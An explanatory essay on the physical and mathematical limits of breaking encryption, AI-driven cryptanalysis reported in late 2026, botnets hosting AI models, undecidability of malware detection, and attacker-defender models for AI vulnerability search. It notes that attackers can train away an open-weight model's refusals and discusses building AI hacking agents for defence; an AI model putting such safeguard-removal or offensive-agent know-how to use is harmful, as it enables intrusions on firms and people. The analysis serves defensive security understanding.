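Exhaustive search works on short keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Searching for a 128-bit key the same way would take today's largest AI data centre about twelve times the age of the universe, and would use as much electricity as the world would generate in 47 million years at its current rate.

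A superhuman engineer would presumably design better chips, but the room for improvement is less than a factor of five billion. To finish in ten years, the data centre would need chips 17 billion times more efficient, which would break Landauer's limit even if testing each key erased only one bit. An ordinary AES circuit performs tens of thousands of elementary steps for each key. If ten thousand of them erased a bit each, the minimum energy would rise to 2.7 million terawatt-hours, about 90 years of the world's electricity. Cooling the machine doesn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cold saves.

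This limit rules out searching every 256-bit key on any computer that erases bits. The search needs at least 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than 10²² times the roughly 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules the Sun gives off in a year. In deep space, at about 3 K, the search would need a hundredth of that energy, which is still more than 10²⁰ years of the Sun's output.

### Limits on speed, and machines that erase nothing

Physics also limits how fast matter can compute. In 1962, the mathematician Hans Bremermann derived a limit from two standard formulas. Mass m contains energy mc², and quantum mechanics ties energy E to a frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing c² by h gives a maximum of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refined this limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He calculated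 that one kilogram of matter occupying one litre could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits of memory. To do so, it would have to turn all its mass into energy, at a temperature of several hundred million degrees.

These limits are far too high to protect a key. At one operation per key, Lloyd's kilogram would try every 128-bit key in less than a trillionth of a second. It would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years for 256-bit keys, but a machine of the same kind with the mass of the Earth would need 36 seconds. No one knows how to build such a machine, so the energy use of real chips is what protects a 128-bit key today.

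Lloyd's kilogram contains less energy than a 128-bit search would need at room temperature under Landauer's limit. The two results are compatible because Lloyd's machine doesn't have to erase anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, to which Landauer's limit does not apply. A key-search machine could try a key, record whether it worked, then run the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing it. Real circuits still lose some energy at each step, and they lose less only if they run more slowly, so a reversible key-search machine would need an enormous number of slow parts. Nobody has built one at a useful scale. Reversible computing is still an exception, so a claim that thermodynamics forbids a 256-bit search should be limited to machines that erase bits.

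Quantum computers, which work on combinations of many states at once, are the other exception. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search method finds one key among N in about 0.79 × √N steps. For a 128-bit key, this means 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a million steps a second, far beyond present machines, a quantum computer would take about 460,000 years. The steps must run in sequence, so dividing the keys among many machines speeds up the search only by the square root of the number of machines. A million quantum computers would therefore take 460 years rather than six months. A 256-bit key would take 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps, roughly the work of an ordinary search of 128-bit keys. This is why AES with 256-bit keys is on the NSA's list of approved quantum-resistant methods, which Stern (2026) sets out in conference slides.

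Quantum computers threaten public-key cryptography much more than they threaten AES. Tilbrook's shop and a customer's browser use public-key cryptography to agree on an AES key over a line that strangers may be watching. It pairs a public number with a related secret one. The public number determines the secret, so in principle anyone can calculate it, but nobody has published a method that is fast enough on ordinary computers. The RSA system relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve systems rely on a problem about points on a curve. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that solves both problems in a number of steps that grows only modestly with the length of the key. A big enough quantum computer could therefore break keys that ordinary computers cannot. In 2024 NIST published post-quantum standards to replace these systems.

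### Where the arithmetic does not apply

All these figures assume that the attacker has no faster method than trying keys one by one. Shor's method is an extreme example of a faster attack, and milder ones run on ordinary computers. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key has about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, but a known shortcut recovers it in about 2¹²⁸ steps, so engineers treat it as no stronger than a 128-bit AES key. NIST estimates that a 2,048-bit RSA key provides about 112 bits of security.

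AES itself has held up well. The best published attack on full AES-128, from 2011, needs about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is still infeasible. But nobody has proved that a much faster attack is impossible. People trust AES because able people have tried for decades to break it and failed, which gives less assurance against an attacker who is better at mathematics than they were.

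A key may also be far easier to guess than its length suggests. In 2008 Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disclosed that for nearly two years its encryption software had produced only 32,768 different keys of each type and size. A laptop can try them all, whatever their length. Hashes of predictable text have a similar weakness. In late November 2026, amid rumours about AI and encryption, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unpublished paper, to show later that he had known it. A hash doesn't directly reveal the text behind it, but a title is a short string of likely words, so anyone can hash guesses and compare them. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, somebody had found the title by the next morning.

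The same applies to Tilbrook's passwords. If an attacker steals the file of hashed passwords, trying all 2.2 × 10¹⁴ possible passwords of eight characters takes about 3,300 joules at the Bitcoin chip's efficiency, which a kettle uses in a second or two. The firm can increase the energy needed by storing passwords with a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes a million times as much energy, the search needs about 900 kilowatt-hours, several months of a household's electricity. Searching all passwords of sixteen random characters would take about 200 terawatt-hours even with the fast function.

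An attacker who steals a key doesn't have to search for it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a coding error in a very common encryption library that let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. An intruder with administrator's rights on Tilbrook's shop could copy the key from the disk. The physical limits therefore do much to constrain an attacker who holds only encrypted data, but very little to constrain one who gets into the machine that decrypts it.

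### The encryption findings of late 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had improved the known attacks on a weakened version of AES and on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. Neither result affected a system in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration. This helped defenders, who learned of HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on it.

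On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards depend on lattice problems being hard. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum method that beats earlier ones on versions of these problems much larger than those in the standards. At the sizes the standards use, the method needs far more computation than the best known attacks, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains.

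A method can be better in theory and worse in practice, because theory compares how quickly the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose one method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and another takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n². The second is slower at every size up to 1,019 and faster from 1,020 on. For the real algorithm, Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports a preliminary finding by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent researchers, that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not break the smallest versions of the two standards. Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe could have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, so nobody will ever carry out this attack in its present form.

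According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel expects improvements on the result soon, and says the question is whether they could ever reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. Enlarging the standards in a certain way would increase their resistance to quantum attack much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, and to combine two schemes that rely on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Anthropic's other three papers increased its confidence in a slower family of lattice schemes with less internal structure.

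### What the NSA warned about

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government of new findings that affect the security of some of today's cryptography. It called the threat significant, alongside that from quantum computing, and urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers, although many readers had connected the two (report carried by Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

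Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement. Each company's researchers, working independently on models not yet released, had discovered that some cryptographic methods in use online are weaker than experts had believed. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics of the methods and not in the programs that carry them out. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

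They have not named the affected systems or said how much cheaper an attack has become. The NSA's joint statement with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director doesn't name the systems either. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement contains no technical requirements or specific timelines. Separate NSA guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some that are widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe any of these methods as broken. For systems that cannot change yet, the guidance suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

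The most likely candidates are public-key methods, though this is an inference. Post-quantum standards mainly replace RSA and elliptic curves, and the companies say the new standards avoid the weaknesses because they use different mathematics. According to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced the day after the warning that they would move away from P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve. A rumour that AI had cracked 2,048-bit RSA spread before any of these announcements, and nothing published since supports it.

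The US joint statement also said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which, read strictly, does not rule out a threat to a few targets now or to many later. Britain took a similar position. Richard Horne, head of its NCSC, said that organisations with sensitive data or critical systems should migrate faster, and that most others should improve their general security and take "a measured approach" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, was more pessimistic that weekend. She listed attacks on the cryptography behind the global economy among the "potentially catastrophic risks" her agency is tracking (CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*).

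Defenders may need to prepare for an attack before anyone can carry it out, because intelligence agencies record encrypted traffic that they cannot read and keep it until they can. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains this practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing the old cryptographic methods also takes years. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change their signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the target for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor equipment that they cannot upgrade at once, which requires the inner filters and intrusion detection that Tilbrook lacks. Recorded traffic is less of a risk for Tilbrook, because this week's seed orders will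 be of little use to an attacker in 2035.

This episode gives some support to the belief that an AI could compute its way in. The lattice papers are public, their main claims can be checked by computer, and they show an AI producing new cryptanalysis that specialists took seriously. Outsiders cannot check the withheld findings and have to judge them by how companies have responded. Two competitors brought forward an expensive migration, and Cloudflare's chief executive, after a private briefing, called the matter "a big deal" in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. These responses are good evidence that something real exists but poor evidence of its size. Either way, the danger came from better mathematics, not more hardware. The sceptics' arithmetic still holds, but it was never a reason to trust a public-key method whose strength depends on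 what mathematicians have so far failed to find.

### Computation at other people's expense

An attacker can run programs on hijacked computers without paying for them, but the machines still need electricity, memory and connections. Suppose an operator controls 100,000 home computers, a size of botnet that criminals have rented out. Assume that each can spare 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 watts, sends data at 20 megabits per second, and needs 30 milliseconds to get a message to another machine, which are rough figures for ordinary household equipment.

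Together the computers would draw 10 megawatts, about 1% as much as the largest AI data centre. At 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost their owners $36,000 a day in total, or 36 cents each. Few owners would notice the increase in their bills, but some would notice a slow machine with a noisy fan, and endpoint protection can look for programs that keep a processor busy all night.

The botnet would be useless against a well-chosen key. Even at a generously assumed billion keys a second per computer, the whole botnet would need about 10¹⁷ years to try every 128-bit key. The eight billion machines in the forum participants' doubling calculation would still need more than a trillion years.

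Running AI models is a more plausible use of the botnet. A computer with 8 gigabytes to spare can hold a small model of about 12 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it stores each in half a byte. The computer has to read all 6 gigabytes to produce each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. At a typical memory speed of 50 gigabytes a second, it would produce about eight tokens a second. The whole botnet could run 100,000 copies of such a model, which would not need to communicate with each other. This suits work that divides into independent pieces, such as sending fraudulent emails or looking for open ports, but it would not give the attacker the abilities of a stronger model.

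A trillion-parameter model takes 500 gigabytes in the same format, so about 80 of these computers would have to share it, allowing some room for working data. The botnet has enough memory for 1,250 copies. But each token has to pass through all 80 machines in turn, and at 30 milliseconds per transfer, the transfers alone take 2.4 seconds. A thousand tokens, perhaps one step of an agent's work, would take 40 minutes. Each chain of machines could work on many conversations at once, which would raise its total output but not shorten the wait for each agent. A data centre, where the chips sit side by side, would produce the same text in well under a minute.

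The chain is also fragile. If each computer has a 1% chance of going offline in any hour, because its owner shuts the lid or restarts it, the chance that all 80 stay online for the hour is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Spare machines could take over, but this would require more memory and network traffic. Training a new large model this way would be far harder than running one, since the machines would have to exchange much more data.

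A large botnet could run capable agents slowly or weak agents quickly, but it could not easily replace a data centre. This fits the sceptics' doubt about joining random machines over slow links, but it would not reassure a defender much, because attackers need not use home computers. They might hijack a single server with several AI chips, which can hold the whole trillion-parameter model, or use a stolen account with an AI provider. Such servers are much rarer and more closely watched than home computers, and their owners tend to notice unauthorised use.

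### Questions that no program can answer in general

Some problems cannot be solved with any amount of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any question about what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No program can answer such a question correctly for all programs. One example is whether a piece of software ever gives a stranger the customer list.

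Fred Cohen applied the same reasoning to malicious software in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Suppose a perfect checker could correctly report whether any program is a virus. Consider a program that runs this checker on itself, spreads if the answer is no, and does nothing if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the program spreads, so it is a virus. If the answer is yes, the program never spreads, so it is not a virus. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

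Cohen's theorem holds however capable the checker's designer is, so even a superhuman defender could not build a checker that never errs. The theorem does not set a minimum error rate, though. A checker that misjudged one program in a billion would be consistent with the proof and still be very useful to defenders. A designer can also avoid missed viruses by having the checker reject every doubtful program, but it then raises false alarms, and whether those are tolerable depends on the base rate of viruses among the programs checked.

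Attackers face the same barrier when they search for flaws, because no tool can correctly report for every program whether it contains a way in. But an attacker does not need a tool that always works. An input that makes a program misbehave proves that a flaw exists, and anyone can check it by running the program. Showing that no such input exists requires an argument that covers every input, and for some programs nobody will ever find such an argument. This gives the attacker an advantage when the defender has to use software as it is.

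Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle follow every possible state of the machine and settle any question about it. This is infeasible in practice, because even a single kilobyte has 8,192 bits and so 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Lloyd estimated 10¹²⁰ operations for the entire history of the universe.

Defenders have an advantage too, because they can choose what to run. Rice's theorem concerns all programs, but a programmer can write a particular program so that a proof about it is possible. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it doesn't show that the specification itself is right. Tilbrook's whole web shop is far too large and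 changes too often for anyone to have attempted such a proof.

The contractor can get round Cohen's result more easily by listing the programs that staff need and having the laptops refuse all others, as rule 4 does for packets. Each laptop then checks a program's digital signature without analysing what the program does. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in a listed program. The check also relies on public-key signatures, and the NSA has told its operators to remove some of the methods that software makers use for them.

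## Models of who gains more when both sides have more computation

A well-chosen key resists any amount of searching, but most intrusions go through flawed software, and both attackers and defenders can use computers to search for flaws. An attacker can run an AI model over a web shop's code to look for a flaw, and the company that makes the software can run the same model, find the same flaw and repair it. Extra computation therefore doesn't automatically favour the attacker. The outcome depends on how many flaws the software contains, how many each side finds, and how quickly repairs reach the machines that need them.

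### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when an attacker and a defender both increase their spending. Its first example is land war. A country that can afford to wall only half its border gets little from the wall, because the invader goes through the gap. While both armies are small, enlarging both lets the invader send more troops through. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, the invader's extra troops no longer find a weak point.

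Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days. An attacker gets a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. The defender here is everyone who wants the flaw repaired, including the software's maker and outside researchers. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left.

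Suppose a product has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d. A flaw is usable if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't, so the expected number of usable flaws is

N × a × (1 − d).

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally well. If each side finds a tenth of them, the attacker has ten and the defender has fixed one of those, which leaves nine usable. If each finds half, the attacker has 50 and the defender has fixed 25 of those, which leaves 25. If each finds nine tenths, the attacker has 90 and the defender has fixed 81 of those, which leaves nine. Equal improvement helps the attacker until both sides find half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

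The attacker's effort follows the same pattern. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and finding one takes one unit of effort on average. If the defender has already fixed 50, an attacker needs two units to expect one usable flaw. The attacker needs ten units if the defender has fixed 90, and a hundred if the defender has fixed 99, which means finding every flaw in the product. The defender's last few discoveries raise the effort required far more than the first few.

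### One flaw is enough

One usable flaw in a product is often enough for an intruder. Each flaw is usable with probability a × (1 − d), so the chance that at least one of N flaws is usable is 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ᴺ. The table gives the results for a product with 100 flaws and one with ten.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, N = 100 | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws, N = 10 | Chance of at least one |
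|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 1% |

With 100 flaws, a defender who finds 90% of them instead of 50% barely hinders an attacker who needs only one. The attacker's chance of getting in falls below one in ten only when the defender misses about one flaw in a thousand. With ten flaws, the defender can miss one in a hundred and have the same protection.

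Cutting N therefore helps as much as a large improvement in search, and it is often cheaper. A maker can delete features that few customers use. Tilbrook's contractor can't change the shop's code, but can switch off a service or close its port so that strangers can't reach its flaws.

Defenders also benefit when an attack requires several steps. Suppose an intruder needs a usable flaw in the gateway, another in a laptop and a third in the directory server, and has a 63% chance of finding each. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding all three is 25%. However, a stolen password can replace the first flaw, and the formula does not account for this.

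### Repairs that arrive late

The formula treats finding a flaw and fixing it as a single act, but a patch protects only the machines whose owners have installed it. Suppose the patches reach only a share r of machines before attackers strike, and let both sides find a share s of the flaws. The expected number of usable flaws on a typical machine is then

N × s × (1 − r × s).

If every machine is patched in time, r is 1 and the earlier result holds. If only half are, and each side finds 90% of 100 flaws, the attacker can use about 50 flaws instead of nine. The number of usable flaws peaks at s = 1/(2r). When r is a half or less, that peak is at or beyond s = 1, so better search by both sides always helps the attacker.

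Even this is too favourable to the defender, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If there are again 100 flaws and each side finds 90%, the attacker can use 99 of them on a machine that nobody updates, made up of the 90 that the patches reveal and nine of the ten that the defender missed. If the defender had never searched, the attacker would have had only 90, so the search leaves owners who don't update their machines slightly worse off, although it protects those who do.

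*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. Hospitals have reason to be slow, because a faulty patch can stop equipment that patients depend on. Tilbrook waits at most a week for its contractor, and automatic updates would shorten the wait to hours for most of its machines. Turning them on would probably protect a firm of that size more than any AI tool it could buy.

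### Do the flaws run out?

Defenders reach the favourable end of the curve only if they can find most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that defenders cannot do this. He argued that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it takes almost nothing away from them. This is the low end of the model's curve, where the defender's ten fixes remove only one of the attacker's ten flaws.

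The best evidence at the time supported him. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery up to then, though not a conclusive one. The study measured how often people found the same flaws when searching was slow and laborious, so it can't establish what happens when searching becomes easy.

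The overlap between two searches also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist, by the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two independent searches of a program find 30 flaws each, six of them in common. The second search found a fifth of the flaws the first one found, so it presumably found a fifth of all the flaws, for a total of about 150. With one flaw in common, the estimate would be 900. If both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, the true total is higher than the estimate.

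The newest data come from a natural experiment that began in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US technology firms and one bank early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Firms controlled from China could not join. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the two groups' vulnerability disclosures in public records from January 2024 to October 2026. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact vulnerabilities and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. By June their disclosures were more than four times the 2025 average. A better search would have found much less if these products had few flaws left.

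The effect on attackers is less clear. Mosk found that the share of these firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share already under attack when disclosed fell by about 70%. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change, and if that number stays the same while disclosures double, the share halves simply because the total is larger. The data are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weak evidence that attackers lost flaws they would otherwise have used. Such a loss might take longer than six months to show, since some of the flaws fixed in 2026 would have been useful only in later years.

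Another of Mosk's results counts against Rescorla. Independent researchers, who sell their findings to software makers, had no access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Some may have moved because they expected competition, but a drop that large suggests the model was finding many of the flaws they would have found. An attacker facing the same difficulty would also turn to software that nobody had searched as hard, such as the stock-control program that Tilbrook bought from a two-person company.

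Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that no new flaws appear is the least realistic of the three. If programmers add five flaws a month to a product and defenders remove 5% of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at 100, where additions and removals balance. If defenders remove half the flaws each month, the total falls to ten. If programmers then write code ten times as fast, with the same number of flaws per line, the total returns to 100. AI tools can speed up writing code as well as searching it for flaws, and Guo and colleagues cite tests in which leading models often wrote vulnerable code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively only if defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

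### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The independence assumption is also in dispute. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favour the defender. Guo and colleagues consider the opposite possibility. Because AI models' output is partly random, an attacker and a defender may find different flaws in the same program, and the attacker could then profit even if the defender searched harder.

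The dispute over overlap matters most when each side has found about half the flaws, and much less when each has found nearly all of them. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 50, the attacker can use none if both found the same 50, and all 50 of its own if they found opposite halves. If each side finds 90, the defender has missed only ten, so the attacker can use at most ten, whatever the overlap.

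Defenders can also reduce the effect of chance by repeating the search. If one run of a model has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once. This takes ten times as much computation, and it doesn't help with a flaw that the model can't find at all.

### Advantages that the formula leaves out

Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually retry a failed attack with little consequence, while a defender's false alarms disrupt normal work and a missed attack may let an intruder in. An attacker can also check that an exploit works by running it, but a defender who patches the staff gateway has to confirm that the patch stops every version of the attack and that staff can still log in. For these reasons, and because patches spread slowly, Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more in the short term.

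The best reply on checking repairs is that the maker already has much of what it needs, including the attack to run against the repaired program, the source code and usually a large collection of older tests. Mosk found that makers fixed flaws no more slowly despite having far more of them, which supports this reply. But the reply does not address the delay between the maker's patch and the owner's installation of it, which is the strongest part of Guo and colleagues' argument.

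Defenders have another advantage when they have the source code and attackers have only the compiled program, as is often the case, because compiled code is much harder to read. AI is shrinking this advantage because models are getting better at working out what compiled code does. The advantage doesn't exist for open-source software. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that research had not settled whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders more.

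Defenders' control over their own software and networks should be a longer-lasting advantage. A software maker can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and one search protects all its customers. A network's owner can change its layout, record activity on it and set up decoys without telling anyone. Guo and colleagues accept that large organisations have far more computing power and expertise than individual attackers, but expect defenders to need time to use them.

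*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the most capable AI models need more and more computation to run. If this makes the best tools expensive, defenders might be unable to afford them across their whole attack surface, while attackers could still afford to use them on part of it. For example, if a thorough search costs $10,000 a program, a company that relies on a thousand programs would need $10 million to cover them all, while an attacker could search any five for $50,000.

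This is less serious for common software, because the maker's one search serves everyone who uses the program. The argument holds for code that only one company runs, such as the changes the contractor made to Tilbrook's shop. It also depends on the price of searching. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who wrote the 2025 paper with Guo and Potter, said later that year that frontier models were finding zero-days for "a few dollars" (Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*). At that price, searching a thousand programs would cost a few thousand dollars, and the defender's difficulty would be repairing the flaws it found.

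CNAS also expects unreliable AI to hurt defenders more, since attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when a system fails. This applies to criminals who attack thousands of firms at once, but much less to a spy who has to stay hidden for months, because one clumsy step can reveal the whole operation. CNAS's remaining concern is speed. Sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which CNAS gives as one reason why cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI that ran every stage itself would remove that limit. CNAS nevertheless holds that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, and that decisions about research and deployment can still shape which side gains.

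Experts lean towards the view that attackers will gain more. A later edition of the paper by Guo, Potter and their colleagues added a survey of researchers and practitioners, in which the prevailing view was that AI would continue to help attackers more but the gap would narrow. In a separate survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, 57% expected AI to tilt the near-term balance towards attackers. More than eight in ten of the same survey's respondents thought AI would "very likely" improve every defensive capability they were asked about, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These answers are compatible, because AI could improve every defence and still help attackers more. Both surveys record only expectations, and many respondents did not share the 57% majority's view.

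### Building the attacker's tools for the defence

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should develop their own attacking agents. They start from the premise that AI agents make tailored attacks cheap enough to try even on small firms.

Invented figures for Tilbrook illustrate the change. Suppose an expert's week costs $5,000, the attack has a 10% chance of success, and the firm would pay a ransom of $20,000. The expected income is $2,000, so the expert stays away. An agent that costs $50 a run and succeeds once in a hundred attempts has an expected income of $200 a run, so attacking is profitable. Zhuo and colleagues stress that such an agent needn't be an expert hacker, because failures cost so little. If ordinary defences such as a second login factor and prompt patching cut its chance of success to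 one in a thousand, the expected income falls to $20 a run, and attacking Tilbrook loses money, at least until runs get cheaper.

Zhuo and colleagues don't expect safeguards on AI models to prevent this, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals with a small amount of data. They therefore want researchers to build better tests of every stage of an attack, and to train agents to find and exploit flaws instead of scripting the agents' steps. To limit the danger, researchers would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges (simulated networks built for such tests) and use what the agents learn to train separate agents that can only defend.

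The most serious objection is that defensive and offensive agents may be hard to separate. Guo and colleagues list defensive abilities that also serve attackers, including finding vulnerabilities, testing a network for weaknesses and reconstructing a program's source code. And if attackers can train away a model's refusals, as Zhuo and colleagues maintain, they could presumably retrain a leaked defensive agent.

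The flaw-count formula helps to compare the risks. Suppose defenders find 90% of a product's 100 flaws with a tool that attackers lack, while attackers find 10%. One usable flaw remains. If the tool leaks and attackers also reach 90%, nine usable flaws remain. But if defenders stay at 10% and attackers build such a tool themselves, 81 remain. The case for building the tools is strong if attackers will get them anyway, and weak if attackers would get them only through the defenders' research. Evidence on how quickly open-weight models catch up is therefore more useful than the formula for deciding whether to build them.

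A defender doesn't need a working exploit to repair a flaw, but having one helps them decide which flaw to repair first. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited only about 1% of disclosed vulnerabilities within two months. A defender who can't install every patch at once gains a lot from knowing which flaws an attacker could exploit.

### Software with nothing left to find

Search helps an attacker only if there are flaws to find. Formal verification, the method used in the seL4 proof, shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of how it should behave. For the kinds of flaw that the proof rules out, N is zero, so the values of a and d do not matter.

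Consider a small program that copies a customer's name into a space of 64 bytes. If it copies a longer name without checking, the extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use them to take control. A tester can try millions of names and miss the one that causes trouble. A proof covers all of them at once:

- The program refuses any name longer than 64 bytes.
- It numbers the positions in its space from 0 to 63, and copies one byte at a time, to position i, only while i is smaller than the name's length.
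- So i is always below 64, and the program never writes outside its space.

The last statement follows from an invariant, a condition that stays true on every round of the copying. Much of the work in proving larger programs correct is finding the right invariants. The seL4 proof took tens of person-years, and Guo and colleagues note that changing a program means reworking its proof.

AI could make these proofs easier to produce, and checking them favours the defender because a small, trusted program can verify every step, even if the AI that wrote the proof is unreliable. A wrong attempt wastes some time and then fails the check. Guo and colleagues describe systems in which a language model proposes invariants and an automatic solver tests them. They expect such work to be one reason the balance might shift towards defenders in the long run.

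Tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run, give direct evidence that searching verified software finds very little. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported on several years of feeding compilers randomly generated programs, which had revealed more than 325 previously unknown errors. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found errors only in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover.

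Writing software in a language that manages memory automatically prevents nearly all errors like the overlong name, and it takes less work than a full proof for each program. Such errors made up 36% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed vulnerabilities in Mosk's data. Rewriting all the affected code would be a huge job, but it would remove nearly all of these flaws, whatever tools the attackers had. Missing permission checks and other mistakes in a program's logic would remain, and these are harder for a machine to detect.

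An attacker can get past a verified program by finding an assumption in the proof that fails. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, but in 2014 researchers showed that rapidly rereading the same cells in some memory chips could change bits in neighbouring cells. An attacker can also use whatever the specification permits, so a verified gateway will still admit someone with a stolen password.

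## Tests on simulated company networks

The formula for usable flaws requires a figure for the attacker's skill and covers only the search for flaws. An intruder at Tilbrook also has to use the flaws in the right order, gain an administrator's rights, reach the directory server and recover when a step fails. AISI tests whether AI agents can do all of this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks it builds. Every model faces the same network, and the testers can repeat an attack ten times and count the successes without harming a real company.

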